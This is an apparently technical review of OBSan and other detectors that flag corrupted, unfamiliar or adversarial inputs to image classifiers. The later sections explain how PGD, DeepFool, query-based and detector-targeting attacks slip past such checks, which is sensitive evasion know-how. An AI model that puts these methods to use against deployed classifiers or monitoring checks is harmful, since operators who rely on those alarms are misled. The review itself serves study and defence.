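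Several details suggest that the check uses gradients with respect to the weights. In the diagram of a small protected network, a multiplication follows the gradient step, as it would if the program were combining p − u with the features. The check is named "gn2" in the instructions for the released code, probably short for GradNorm with the L2 norm. The best evidence comes from ResNet50, on which Chen and colleagues tested their own check with the L1 norm on the last layer and, in a separate comparison, GradNorm. The false alarm rates and both miss rates match to the hundredth of a percentage point, which would be very unlikely if the two programs calculated different quantities.

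The match also suggests that their version of GradNorm used OBSan's range, with an upper as well as a lower limit. If so, the comparison tested the choice of norm, so the results do not show how OBSan compares with GradNorm as Huang and colleagues designed it.

### Which layers and which norm?

Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers included in the backward check on ResNet50, counting from the output. The adversarial examples came from an attack that uses the network's gradients. The table gives the share of these examples that the check missed.

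| Layers checked | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 20.76% | 0.01% | 16.79% |
| Last two | 100.00% | 1.00% | 71.74% |
| Last three | 100.00% | 13.18% | 72.62% |
| Last four | not tested | 24.53% | not tested |
| Last five | not tested | 18.82% | not tested |

The last layer alone gave the best result with every norm. With L2, the false alarm rate stayed near 6% throughout, so a more lenient alarm does not explain the extra misses.

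The program probably merges the layers' gradients into one length, because adding a layer increased the number of misses. If each layer had its own fixed range and any violation raised the alarm, an extra layer could not have increased them. In ResNet50 with ten classes, the last layer has 20,480 weights and the layer before it has about a million. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries, so the larger layer could easily dominate the total. That would explain why L1 went from catching 79% of the adversarial examples to catching none. A separate range for each layer would avoid this, though it might cause more false alarms.

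An error in the gradient calculation may also have affected the results for several layers. TVM was built mainly to run networks forwards, so Chen and colleagues wrote a backward step for each type of layer. For ReLU, the correct step passes the gradient through if the neuron was on and replaces it with zero if the neuron was off. Their published formula instead tests whether the incoming gradient is positive. If a neuron was on and the incoming gradient is −0.4, the correct result is −0.4, but the formula gives 0. The error may be only in the notation. The single-layer check would be unaffected either way, because no ReLU lies between the last layer's weights and the class scores.

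Huang and colleagues, who tested unfamiliar images, also got their best results from the last layer. The average miss rate was 54.7% for that layer, 69.4% for all layers together and 73.5% for the first block of layers. The two groups reached the same conclusion with different networks and unwanted inputs, but Chen and colleagues warn that other layers may be needed in some networks, such as very shallow ones.

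The two groups' results differ on which norm works better. For Huang and colleagues, L1 did much better, missing 54.7% on average against 76.8% for L2. They suggest this is because L1 gives every entry equal weight, whereas L2 emphasises the largest entries. For example, the feature vectors (6, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3) both have an L2 length of 6, but their L1 lengths are 6 and 12. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, L2 missed fewer adversarial examples on ResNet50 and fewer unfamiliar images, though with more false alarms. If their GradNorm results represent the L1 version, L1 also missed 11.04% of adversarial examples on DenseNet121, against 0.02% for L2, while both caught all of them on GoogLeNet.

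One possible explanation is that the attack makes a few features very large. That would increase the L2 length more than the L1 length, and OBSan's upper limit would catch it. GradNorm has no upper limit, so it could not catch the attack this way. The published error rates do not separate alarms above the range from alarms below it, so they cannot confirm this explanation. An owner could check it by recording the two kinds of alarm separately during testing, and could then choose the norm and the two percentiles to suit the inputs that matter most.

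## Which corrupted and unfamiliar inputs leave the normal range?

Images with noise-filled patches push many neurons out of range, and OBSan's forward check caught nearly all of them on two of the three networks tested. Unfamiliar images are much harder to detect. The backward check missed more than half of the chest X-rays given to classifiers of animals and vehicles. One likely reason is that a range check mainly detects activations that are too strong, whereas unfamiliar images often produce weak ones.

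### Noise, blur and low contrast

Chen and colleagues tested OBSan on three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They made 10,000 corrupted images by filling random regions of CIFAR-10's training photographs with noise. They ran the same images through three other detectors. Each cell of the table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary test photographs.

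| Detector | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSan forward check | 10.57% / 1.11% | 0.06% / 2.52% | 0.32% / 1.27% |
| Coverage detector | 0.00% / 52.62% | 0.00% / 31.55% | 0.00% / 38.65% |
| DLA | 77.55% / 20.46% | 67.63% / 16.3% | 16.91% / 17.87% |
| ANR | 42.49% / 62.92% | 58.81% / 80.75% | 63.53% / 65.11% |

DLA trains extra classifiers to recognise suspicious inputs, and ANR alters the image and checks whether the network's label changes. The coverage detector, which is based on the neuron ranges of Ma and colleagues, caught every corrupted image but also flagged between a third and a half of the ordinary ones. It resembles the forward check, so the difference probably comes from OBSan's threshold, which allows a small number of violations.

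The undamaged originals of the corrupted images had helped to set the ranges, so they would have caused no violations without the noise. A new photograph might cause a few violations even when undamaged, which would make damage slightly easier to detect. In this respect the test was, if anything, slightly harder than real use.

Noise is easy for a range check to detect, however, because neurons in the first layers respond to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a patch of random noise is full of them. Blur reduces these differences by replacing each pixel with an average of those around it. The first convolutional layer takes the same weighted sums of neighbouring pixels at every position, so away from the image's edges, each sum for the blurred image is an average of sums for the sharp image. An average cannot exceed the largest value that went into it, so if the sharp image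 stayed within the first layer's ranges, the blurred one does too.

Low contrast works in a similar way. Fading an image towards plain grey moves each first-layer sum towards its value for a grey image. If the sums for the original and grey images are both within range, so is every value in between. Deeper layers could still go out of range under either kind of damage, because this simple relation doesn't hold after ReLU. But Chen and colleagues tested only noise, so their low miss rates are weak evidence about how well the method detects the effects of a dirty lens or fog.

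### Chest X-rays in a classifier of animals and vehicles

Chen and colleagues used 10,000 chest X-rays from a medical collection as unfamiliar inputs. This should have been an easy test because X-rays look little like frogs or trucks. The table again gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Detector | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSan backward check | 65.36% / 6.11% | 77.78% / 9.17% | 55.02% / 6.69% |
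| ViM | 24.99% / 13.46% | 75.79% / 10.55% | 28.45% / 14.71% |
| GradNorm | 82.61% / 4.11% | 78.61% / 6.46% | 88.48% / 3.89% |
| ODIN | 96.58% / 1.55% | 97.96% / 3.67% | 91.79% / 2.29% |

ViM measures how far the last layer's features stray from the directions in which ordinary features vary, and combines this with the class scores. ODIN changes the image slightly to raise the network's confidence, then measures that confidence. GradNorm, the gradient detector that inspired the backward check, probably ran here with OBSan's range rather than its own.

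A miss rate of 65% is poor but better than chance, since an alarm that flagged a random 6% of all images would miss 94% of the X-rays. On GoogLeNet, ODIN did worse than chance, flagging 2.04% of the X-rays but 3.67% of the ordinary photographs.

On ResNet50, ViM caught about 75% of the X-rays, compared with 35% for the backward check, but its false alarm rate was twice as high, a difference of seven percentage points. The published results don't compare the two detectors at the same false alarm rate, which a fair ranking would require, but the extra false alarms are unlikely to account for a 40-point difference in detection. On GoogLeNet, the two had similar false alarm rates and missed a similar share of the X-rays, so ViM's advantage depends on the network.

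Chen and colleagues do not give a miss rate for the forward check on X-rays, but they rate the check as unsuitable for unfamiliar inputs. Their plot of violation counts shows that most X-rays push about as many neurons out of range as ordinary photographs do.

They attribute this to visual features that unfamiliar images often share with the training images. A fish and a dog, for instance, may both be yellowish and round. This explanation is plausible for fish but less so for X-rays. Two earlier lines of research on the last hidden layer offer other explanations, which at first seem to contradict each other.

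### Evidence for unusually strong activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) report in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images can make some neurons unusually active. They recorded the activations entering the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For photographs from these classes, every neuron had roughly the same mean activation. For photographs of plants outside these classes, the means varied widely, and some were very high. Scenes, textures and random noise gave similar patterns.

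These strong activations can raise the class scores and make the network look confident. ReAct therefore caps them, replacing each activation x with min(x, c), where c is a single limit for the whole layer, and then computes the class scores as usual. The detector raises an alarm if the energy score, a summary of the class scores, differs too much from that of ordinary images. The table shows the average miss rate over four collections of unfamiliar images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

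| Share of ordinary activations below c | c | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.41% |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.57% |
| 95% | 1.50 | 35.39% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 31.43% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.51% |
| 65% | 0.50 | 74.62% |

Capping the top 1% of activations, which may well be outside a neuron's normal range, gives about half of the best improvement. The other half comes from capping activations between 1.00 and 2.25, which ordinary images also produce quite often. So the best cap is far below the maximum that a range check would use, and an activation can be high enough to mislead the class scores without exceeding that maximum.

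#### Does batch normalisation cause them?

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation is partly responsible. This is a common step that rescales the values in a network, using a mean and a variance recorded during training:

BatchNorm(z) = γ (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here γ and β are numbers learned in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images, and that γ is 1 and β is 0. If an unfamiliar image produces 5, the rescaled value is (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6, six standard deviations above the mean. If instead a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 were computed from similar unfamiliar images, the rescaled value would be 0.

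When Sun and colleagues made this replacement for a batch of unfamiliar images, the strong activations disappeared and detection improved. They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. For the plant images, the AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for the cap. A deployed network cannot make this replacement because doing so requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar.

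Networks trained with weight normalisation or group normalisation showed similar patterns, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause. The cap also lowered the average miss rate in these networks, from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation and from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation. Sun and colleagues call their account "one plausible explanation" and leave the deeper cause open.

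#### A high mean is not a violation

Some neurons might also have a high mean on a collection of plants simply because they activate on more of the images. Suppose a neuron responds to leaves. On ImageNet, it has an activation of 4 for 5% of the images and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 0.2. On the plants, it has an activation of 3 for 80% of the images and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 2.4. The mean is twelve times higher, which makes the plants look abnormal as a collection, but the activation for each image is still within the neuron's ImageNet range of 0 to 4.

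This cannot explain everything, since the cap does improve detection on single images. But it means that the published averages do not show how many neurons a single unfamiliar image pushes out of range. Finding that number would require counting the violations directly.

The effect is also weaker in the kind of classifier on which OBSan was tested. On a CIFAR-10 network, the cap lowered the average miss rate only from 35.60% to 32.91%. The layer matters too, since capping activations after any of the first three blocks of the ImageNet network made detection worse than no cap. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simple features in early layers, such as edges, which ordinary and unfamiliar images share.

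### Evidence for missing features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that an unfamiliar object may instead be recognisable by what it lacks. The paper starts from a simple detector that raises an alarm when the highest class score is low. Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations that enter the last layer.

Suppose the rooster class has a weight of 1 for each of three neurons, which respond to a beak, a comb and the colour white. A typical rooster gives them activations of 3, 3 and 2, so its score is 8. A chest X-ray might give 0, 0 and 2, for a score of 2. The low score shows that something is wrong, even though every activation is within its normal range.

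Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. About ten neurons had activations above 1 for images from the six known classes, compared with about six for images from the four withheld classes. The difference held at every activation threshold except the lowest.

A second experiment tested whether the missing activity came from the object or from its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs. They blurred the object in each picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which neurons' activations changed. A neuron whose activation fell was evidently responding to the object. They then gave the network 857 pictures of seven other kinds of object, such as cats and buses, and worked out how much each neuron contributed to the change in the highest class score.

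For the picture with the lowest score, neurons of this kind with a positive weight accounted for 6.2 points of a total drop of about 7.5. Another 1.1 points came from neurons that lower the score and become more active when an object is missing. The first group also explained nearly all of the variation between the 857 pictures. This is good evidence about how the class score works, but it comes from one network. The blur also left the objects' outlines in place, so it may not have revealed neurons that respond only to outlines.

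The Mahalanobis detector records the average activations for each class and measures how far a new image's activations are from the nearest average, allowing for how neurons vary together. It counts a deviation in any neuron, even one that doesn't matter for the predicted class. Dietterich and Guyer also used the hypothesis to predict that this detector would do worse than the highest class score, and it did. The table gives the AUROC for classes withheld from the same collection.

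| Collection | Highest class score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easier classes | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, harder classes | 73.2% | 51.5% |

Like the Mahalanobis detector, OBSan's forward check ignores how much a neuron contributes to the answer. It adds one to the violation count for each neuron outside its range. The comparison is indirect because the Mahalanobis distance also reflects many small deviations that a range check misses, but it gives little reason to expect that simply counting unusual neurons will work well.

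### Why a range check cannot see a missing feature

The two accounts are compatible, because an unfamiliar image can activate fewer neurons than an ordinary one and still activate a few of them very strongly. ReAct's results fit this pattern. Its detector flags images with weak class scores, in line with the familiarity hypothesis, and the cap helps by reducing strong stray activations that would otherwise raise those scores.

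Dietterich and Guyer tested mostly small networks with 6 to 10 known classes, and their unfamiliar images came from withheld classes in the same collection. Sun and colleagues found the strongest effect in a network with 1,000 classes, tested on images from other collections. Some of the disagreement between the two groups may come from how far the unfamiliar images were from the training images, or from the number of known classes. Distance alone does not seem to be enough to cause many violations, because the X-rays are very far from CIFAR-10 and still caused few.

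The usefulness of range checks depends heavily on which effect dominates. ReLU never outputs less than zero, and most neurons output zero for many ordinary images, so the lower end of a neuron's range is usually zero. A strong activation can exceed the upper end, but a missing feature only produces a zero, which falls within that range.

Placing the check before ReLU, as OBSan appears to do, does not solve the problem. The sum can then be negative, but a neuron that responds to beaks has a low sum for every ordinary truck, so a low sum does not distinguish an X-ray from a truck.

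Separate ranges for each class can help. If every calibration picture of a rooster activates the beak neuron to at least 1.5, the neuron's range for that class starts at 1.5. An X-ray that the network labels as a rooster but that gives this neuron an activation of 0 then falls outside the range. However, a single calibration picture of a rooster with its head turned away is enough to lower the limit to 0, and a few such pictures are likely among thousands per class. A limit at the 1st percentile would be less sensitive to these exceptions.

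The backward check can respond to weak features because it has a lower limit and its gradient length depends on the features' overall size. But a stronger activation in one feature can offset weaker activations in others. Suppose an ordinary image gives ten features an activation of 1, so their length is √10. An unfamiliar image that gives six features an activation of 1 and one an activation of 2 also has a length of √(6 + 4) = √10. If the network is equally confident about both images, the check cannot distinguish them.

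*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) instead looks for information that a network detects but doesn't use. It starts with a network trained on a large and varied collection, whose early layers respond to many kinds of feature. The method works out which part of a layer's features the final result accounts for, then measures the angle between that part and the full set of features. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine of this angle, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An X-ray could score highly even if all its activations were modest, as long as much of what the early layers detected played no part in the result.

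### Withholding classes from the box monitor

Henzinger and colleagues tested their box monitor, which keeps separate ranges for each class, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In each test they trained a network on the first k classes of a dataset, built the boxes from the same training images, and ran test images from all the classes through the network. They varied k from 2 to 9 for the three datasets with ten classes, and reported results for up to 20 known classes for the traffic signs, which have 43.

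This design has a clear advantage over testing with X-rays. Known and withheld classes come from the same collection, so they have the same size, format and style. The monitor cannot separate them just by detecting that one set is grey and the other in colour. The results did not depend much on which classes were known.

Henzinger and colleagues compared the monitor with a confidence threshold of 0.9 or 0.99, adjusted for the number of classes. The threshold performed poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes. A plot for a network trained on three kinds of clothing shows why. When given a fourth kind, the network mostly assigned at least one of the three classes a probability near zero, as it did for the familiar kinds, so it rarely appeared uncertain. Combining the threshold with the boxes did not clearly improve on the boxes alone.

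The results appear as bar charts without exact rates. An alarm counts as correct if the network's label was wrong, whether the image belonged to a withheld class or the network misclassified a known one. This hardly matters for digits, because the networks were about 99% accurate. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% depending on the number of known classes. If the lowest figure belongs to the network with nine known classes, it misclassified about 2,600 of the 9,000 known test images, while only 1,000 images came from the withheld class. Most of the correct alarms in that test could then have been for misclassified known images, which are useful to catch but don't show that the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

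One variant of the monitor also built its boxes from the test images of the known classes, to imitate a monitor with complete calibration data, whose boxes would no longer grow. As expected, its false alarms disappeared, but this does not show how a deployed monitor would perform, because the test images had helped to build the boxes. Adding these images also widened the boxes, but in many cases this barely reduced the number of correct alarms. So at least some of the undetected images were missed for reasons other than a narrow gap that more data would open or close.

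### Near and far

Unfamiliar images are usually harder to detect when they resemble a known class. A network trained on 50 breeds of dog may label a 51st as one of them with high confidence, because nearly all the expected features are there. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It measures how far a new class is from the known ones by counting steps through a hierarchy of categories, so that researchers can test near and far classes separately.

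Dietterich and Guyer's experiments support the same conclusion. On ImageNet, detecting withheld classes by the highest class score gave an AUROC of 81.8% for the easier set and 73.2% for the harder one. In the test with blurred objects, the unfamiliar images that looked least suspicious activated the network's object features even more strongly than typical images of the predicted class did. A check for weak activations would miss these images. A range check could detect them only if some activations exceeded their recorded maximum, but the images may just contain very clear examples of familiar features.

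Among inputs that look very different from the training data, how different they look does not reliably predict whether they will be detected. The table shows miss rates from tests by Sun and colleagues, again at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Network and detector | Plants | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 97.00% | 98.50% | 98.40% | 55.80% |
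| MobileNet, ReAct | 42.40% | 47.69% | 51.56% | 38.42% |
| MobileNet, Mahalanobis | 62.11% | 47.82% | 52.09% | 92.38% |

On ResNet-50, textures were the hardest collection for ReAct and the easiest for the Mahalanobis detector. On MobileNet, a smaller network for phones, the reverse was true. On scenes, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than chance with ResNet-50 but about as well as ReAct with MobileNet. So a miss rate measured on one network is weak evidence about another, even with the same detector and images. These scores are from 2021, and they remain useful for this pattern rather than for the ranking of the methods.

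An owner can also improve the network's features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten classes of CIFAR-100 as the known ones and another ten as unfamiliar, then trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the detector used only the scores of the ten known classes. The extra training raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, probably because the network had to learn more specific features to tell 90 classes apart. The Mahalanobis detector hardly benefited, reaching only 58.8%. Better features therefore may not improve a check on activations, so an owner who retrains a network this way should measure the range check again.

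More training does not help if a familiar object appears next to an unfamiliar one. A picture of a dog beside an unknown machine activates all the dog features, so the highest class score stays high, and Dietterich and Guyer expect the machine to go unnoticed. They suggest running an object detector first and checking each object separately. This would also make sense for a range check with one range per channel, since a strong response to the dog can mask a weaker one to the machine. It only works if the object detector finds the machine.

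## Does the check catch adversarial examples, and does it hold when the attacker expects it?

In their main test, Chen and colleagues found that OBSan's checks caught at least 97% of adversarial examples, and usually more than 99.9%. But the attack was not designed to get past the checks, and it could change the images far more than is usual for small photographs. A second test allowed only smaller changes, but the attacker tried again whenever the program withheld its answer. More than a quarter of these attacks succeeded against both checks together. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately keeps the network's values within their normal ranges.

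### Why a faint change can move many neurons

A network labels a picture a rooster if the rooster score is higher than every other score. Suppose the hen score comes second. Leaving out the constants, the gap between them is

z_rooster − z_hen = Σⱼ (W_rooster,j − W_hen,j) hⱼ

where h and W are again the last layer's features and weights. To change the label to hen, an attacker has to bring this gap below zero. Suppose the gap is 2, and there are 400 features whose weights for the two classes differ by 0.1. Moving each feature by slightly more than 0.05 in the right direction is enough, because 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2. If the features normally range from 0 to 2, each has moved by only about 2.5% of its range. Most would stay inside it, so the violation count might not rise at all.

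How far the neurons move depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that works in small steps. At each step, it calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, and changes the pixels that way. It then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the perturbation budget, written ε. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can keep raising the hen score long after the label has changed to hen. If PGD moved each feature by 1 instead of 0.05, many features would leave their ranges.

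A range check may therefore catch an adversarial example because the attack kept altering the input after the label had changed. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes gives the check much less to detect.

### 10,000 adversarial examples per network

Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of their three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using PGD with a budget of 0.3. They ran the attack on the original PyTorch models, which had no checks, and confirmed that every example also fooled the compiled program. The table shows the share of these examples that each detector missed.

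| Detector | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSan forward check | 2.35% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| OBSan backward check | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Coverage detector | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DLA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| ViM | 8.60% | 57.29% | 0.06% |
| ANR | 86.23% | 63.15% | 74.48% |

The introduction to the OBSan paper gives a miss rate of "less than 0.5%", but the forward check on ResNet50 missed 235 of the 10,000 examples, or 2.35%. The claim may be based on the average of the six OBSan results, which is 0.40%. For someone who uses only the forward check on a ResNet50, 2.35% is the more relevant figure.

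Several other detectors did as well as the backward check or better. The coverage detector and DLA caught everything, though with many more false alarms. ODIN missed almost nothing and had fewer false alarms than the backward check on all three networks. The test may be easy, since detectors with such different designs all came close to a perfect score.

### How large is a budget of 0.3?

The budget limits the change to each pixel separately. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.3 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to about 76 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use 8/255, about 0.03, so the budget in this test was almost ten times as large.

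Chen and colleagues don't state the scale of the attack budget. They describe 0.3 as the attack software's default, and they call the 0.035 in their second test a low budget. The lower figure is close to 8/255, which fits a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could turn any photograph with brightness values between 0.2 and 0.8 into a plain grey square. Such a change would be far too visible to fit their own description of adversarial examples as images that look identical to normal ones.

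The larger budget matters inside the network too. Suppose a neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of 27 values, from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and its weights have an average size of 0.2. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can change the sum by at most 27 × 0.2 × ε, which is about 0.17 when ε is 8/255 and 1.62 when ε is 0.3. If the sum normally varies between −1 and 1, the larger change could easily push it out of range, but the smaller one would do so only if the sum was already near its limit.

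### What happens with smaller changes?

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that can be added to a finished network without retraining it, including ODIN, ViM and ReAct but not OBSan. PGD at 8/255 changed the label of 99.88% of the CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker has little need for a perturbation budget of 0.3. With thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, 13 of the 16 detectors missed more than 90% of the adversarial examples. The best, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, missed 47.81%. ODIN missed 99.73%, though it missed almost none in the test by Chen and colleagues.

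The smaller budget probably explains part of this reversal. Another likely reason is that most of these detectors flag scores that are too weak, whereas PGD can make the network more confident than it is on ordinary images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, nine of the detectors had an AUROC below 1%, where guessing would give 50%. These nine separated attacks from ordinary images almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, so an alarm for unusually strong scores would have caught nearly all the attacks.

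This favours OBSan's backward check, which has both an upper and a lower limit. It may also explain ODIN's good result in the earlier comparison, if Chen and colleagues gave ODIN a range with two limits, as they probably did for GradNorm.

However, an upper limit helps only against attacks that overshoot. Lorenz and colleagues also used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table gives the AUROC on the same ImageNet network.

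| Detector | PGD at 4/255 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 49.18% |
| Energy score | 0.12% | 63.79% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | 65.46% |
| ReAct | 4.15% | 62.88% |
| ViM | 5.16% | 59.88% |

The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect against PGD and no better than guessing against DeepFool. The other four scored far below 50% against PGD and slightly above it against DeepFool, so an upper limit that caught the PGD examples would have been of little use against DeepFool. PGD was the only attack Chen and colleagues tried that had access to the network's gradients, and their near-perfect results may not carry over to attacks of the other kind. The 2024 figures are identical for two of the five combinations of network and dataset, which suggests a copying error, so the results given here come from the other three.

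Even smaller changes are harder to detect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness step per pixel. Nine detectors flagged between 4.02% and 12.95% of the altered images, while flagging at random would have caught 5%. With changes this small, the classifier may still have labelled some images correctly, so not every missed image was necessarily a successful attack.

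Chen, Li and colleagues argue that the detectors were right not to flag these images, because a stop sign with invisible changes is still a picture of a stop sign and belongs with the ordinary images. That is reasonable for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it does not help an operator, who needs to know that the network has mistaken the sign for something else. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a poor detector of attacks.

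### An attacker who sees only the answers

Many attackers cannot look inside the network, but they can send an image to an online service, read the prediction, change the image slightly and try again. Chen and colleagues found that an image close to fooling the network usually sets off the alarm before the predicted label changes. They suggest that the program then return an empty answer, so the attacker doesn't learn whether the latest change helped.

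The test used the ResNet50 classifier, 100 CIFAR-10 images and an attack based on random search. The network already misclassified two of the images, which left 98. The attacker had either a large budget and up to 50 queries per image, or a small budget and up to 500. The table gives the share of images for which the attack succeeded, averaged over five runs, and the average number of queries.

| Protection | Success, budget 0.3 | Queries | Success, budget 0.035 | Queries |
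|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.59% | 2 | 63.68% | 127 |
| Forward check | 8.66% | 20 | 57.32% | 131 |
| Backward check | 98.49% | 5 | 31.61% | 146 |
| Both checks | 5.38% | 21 | 28.60% | 139 |

The forward check worked very well at the large budget, which fits its results on corrupted images, since large random changes resemble the patches of noise it detects best. At the small budget, it saved only about six of the 98 images. Adding it to the backward check saved three more than the backward check alone, too few to say with confidence that the combination is better.

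The backward check had the opposite pattern. At a budget of 0.3, it had caught at least 99.98% of the PGD examples, but it stopped almost none of these attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the check is especially sensitive to gradient-based attacks because it also uses gradients. They think the images altered at the small budget resemble unfamiliar natural ones.

Another possible explanation involves the last layer's gradient length, which equals a confidence factor times the size of the features. Where the label changes, two classes are equally probable. If each has a probability of 0.5 and the other eight have almost none, the confidence factor is about 0.63, compared with 0.949 at full confidence. An attack that moves in small steps has to pass through this region, where the gradient length may fall below its lower limit. A large change can jump across the region and land where the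 network is confidently wrong. The attack at the large budget was evidently making such jumps, because it needed only about two queries per image against the unprotected network. PGD also ends up far past the boundary, but probably with features large enough to push the gradient length above its upper limit.

Chen and colleagues report that the two checks together stop 77% of attacks on average. The checks work very well against crude changes but much less well against subtle ones, which are the greater worry because a person looking at the picture is less likely to notice them.

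The success rates are also per image, but an attacker may not care which image works. If outcomes for different images are independent, an attacker who tries ten images against both checks has about a 97% chance of fooling the network at least once at the small budget (1 − (1 − 0.286)¹⁰), and about a 42% chance at the large budget.

The attacker in this experiment adapted only by undoing the last change and trying a random one whenever the program gave no answer. But a missing answer also shows that the last change set off the alarm, so an attacker could learn which changes to avoid. The paper's appendices describe how the checks fit into the program and how the program calculates gradients, but they contain no stronger attack.

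### What happened to earlier detectors?

An adaptive attacker knows about the check and searches for an input that fools the network without being flagged. Detectors have a long record of failing against such attackers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Adaptive attackers defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

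One of the ten detectors was a digit classifier trained to put adversarial examples in a class of their own. It detected 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't take it into account. When the attacker did, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image had to be only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner concluded that these detectors relied on side effects of the attacks that existed at the time, which an attacker could remove, rather than on properties intrinsic to adversarial examples.

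Later defences repeated the pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 had only made the network's gradients hard for attackers to use. Another re-test broke all 13 defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-tested a well-known detector from 2018 and found adversarial examples that it missed. The detector's original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not have revealed false alarms.

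An attacker can also target the detector itself. Chen, Li and colleagues altered ordinary and unfamiliar images by at most 1/255 to make the detector flag the ordinary ones and miss the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the miss rate for unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary images.

| Detector | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 51.67% | 99.98% |
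| ODIN | 25.76% | 93.45% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.01% | 89.75% |
| ODIN, network also trained on unrelated images | 4.17% | 99.02% |
| ODIN, network also trained on altered images of both kinds | 4.48% | 41.59% |

The detector that performed best without an attack became almost useless under attack. Training the network on altered images helped a lot, but the detector still missed two fifths of the unfamiliar images. On a dataset of traffic signs, the same training kept the miss rate below 1%.

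Alarms on ordinary images are also dangerous. If a car's software discards any sign that sets off the alarm, an attacker can make it ignore a stop sign without changing the predicted label. OBSan's normal design is less exposed to this attack than the version that withholds answers from online attackers, because the normal design returns the prediction along with the alert.

### Why robust detection would imply robust classification

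Detecting an adversarial example is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than one might expect, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier equally robust at ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use.

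For this proof, a detector is robust on a picture if it meets two conditions. It must label the original correctly without an alarm. For every altered version within distance ε, it must either give the correct label or raise the alarm. The new classifier then works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that doesn't set off the alarm, and return the detector's label for that image.
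3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and an attacker has changed a picture of a rooster by up to 4. If the altered picture sets off the alarm, the classifier searches within 4 steps of it for an image that doesn't. The search always succeeds because the original rooster is in that region and causes no alarm. It may find a different image first, but any image it finds is within 4 + 4 = 8 steps of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it doesn't raise an alarm for that image, it must label it "rooster".

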